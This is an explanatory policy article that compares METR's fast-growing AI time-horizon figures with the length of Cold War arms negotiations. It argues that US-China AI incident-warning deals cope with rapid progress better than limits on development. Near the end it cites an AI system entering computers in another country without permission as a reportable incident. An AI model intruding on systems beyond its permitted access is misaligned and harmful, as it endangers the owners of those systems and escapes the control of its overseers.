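METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its tasks, mostly software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

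The table shows how far the time horizon would grow from 27 hours if this rate continued for as long as some Cold War negotiations took.

| Cold War case | Time taken | Time horizon by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident conventions, from Chernobyl to adoption | 5 months | 71 hours |
| Hotline, from the Cuban missile crisis to signature | 8 months | 126 hours, or three working weeks |
| Accidents Measures Agreement, from the opening of the SALT talks | 22 months | About 1,900 hours, or nearly a working year |
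| SALT I, from the opening of the talks | 30 months | About 8,700 hours, or more than four working years |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because the trend could slow well before then, and skill at software tasks is not the same as danger. But the comparison shows that a team that spent thirty months negotiating a limit on AI might find that the models it started with no longer mattered. During the SALT talks, by contrast, the two sides' missiles improved and multiplied but were still recognisably the same weapons when the leaders signed.

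Washington and Beijing quickly promised to warn each other of AI incidents. They announced the incident channel about two months after OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's break-ins on 21 July 2026, and five days after Bessent proposed it. By that measure they moved faster than the states that met after Chernobyl, although Xi had reportedly favoured an emergency channel since 2023. Putting the promise into practice has taken longer. The Cold War hotline was carrying messages ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum. Nearly eight weeks after the Washington summit, the public still did not know who would answer an AI warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

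Rapid progress in AI is less of a problem for agreements to warn each other of incidents than for limits on development, provided the governments define an incident by its effects. A rule about models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would soon miss dangerous ones, but a duty to report any AI system that enters computers in the other country without permission would apply equally well to models with time horizons of a day or a year.
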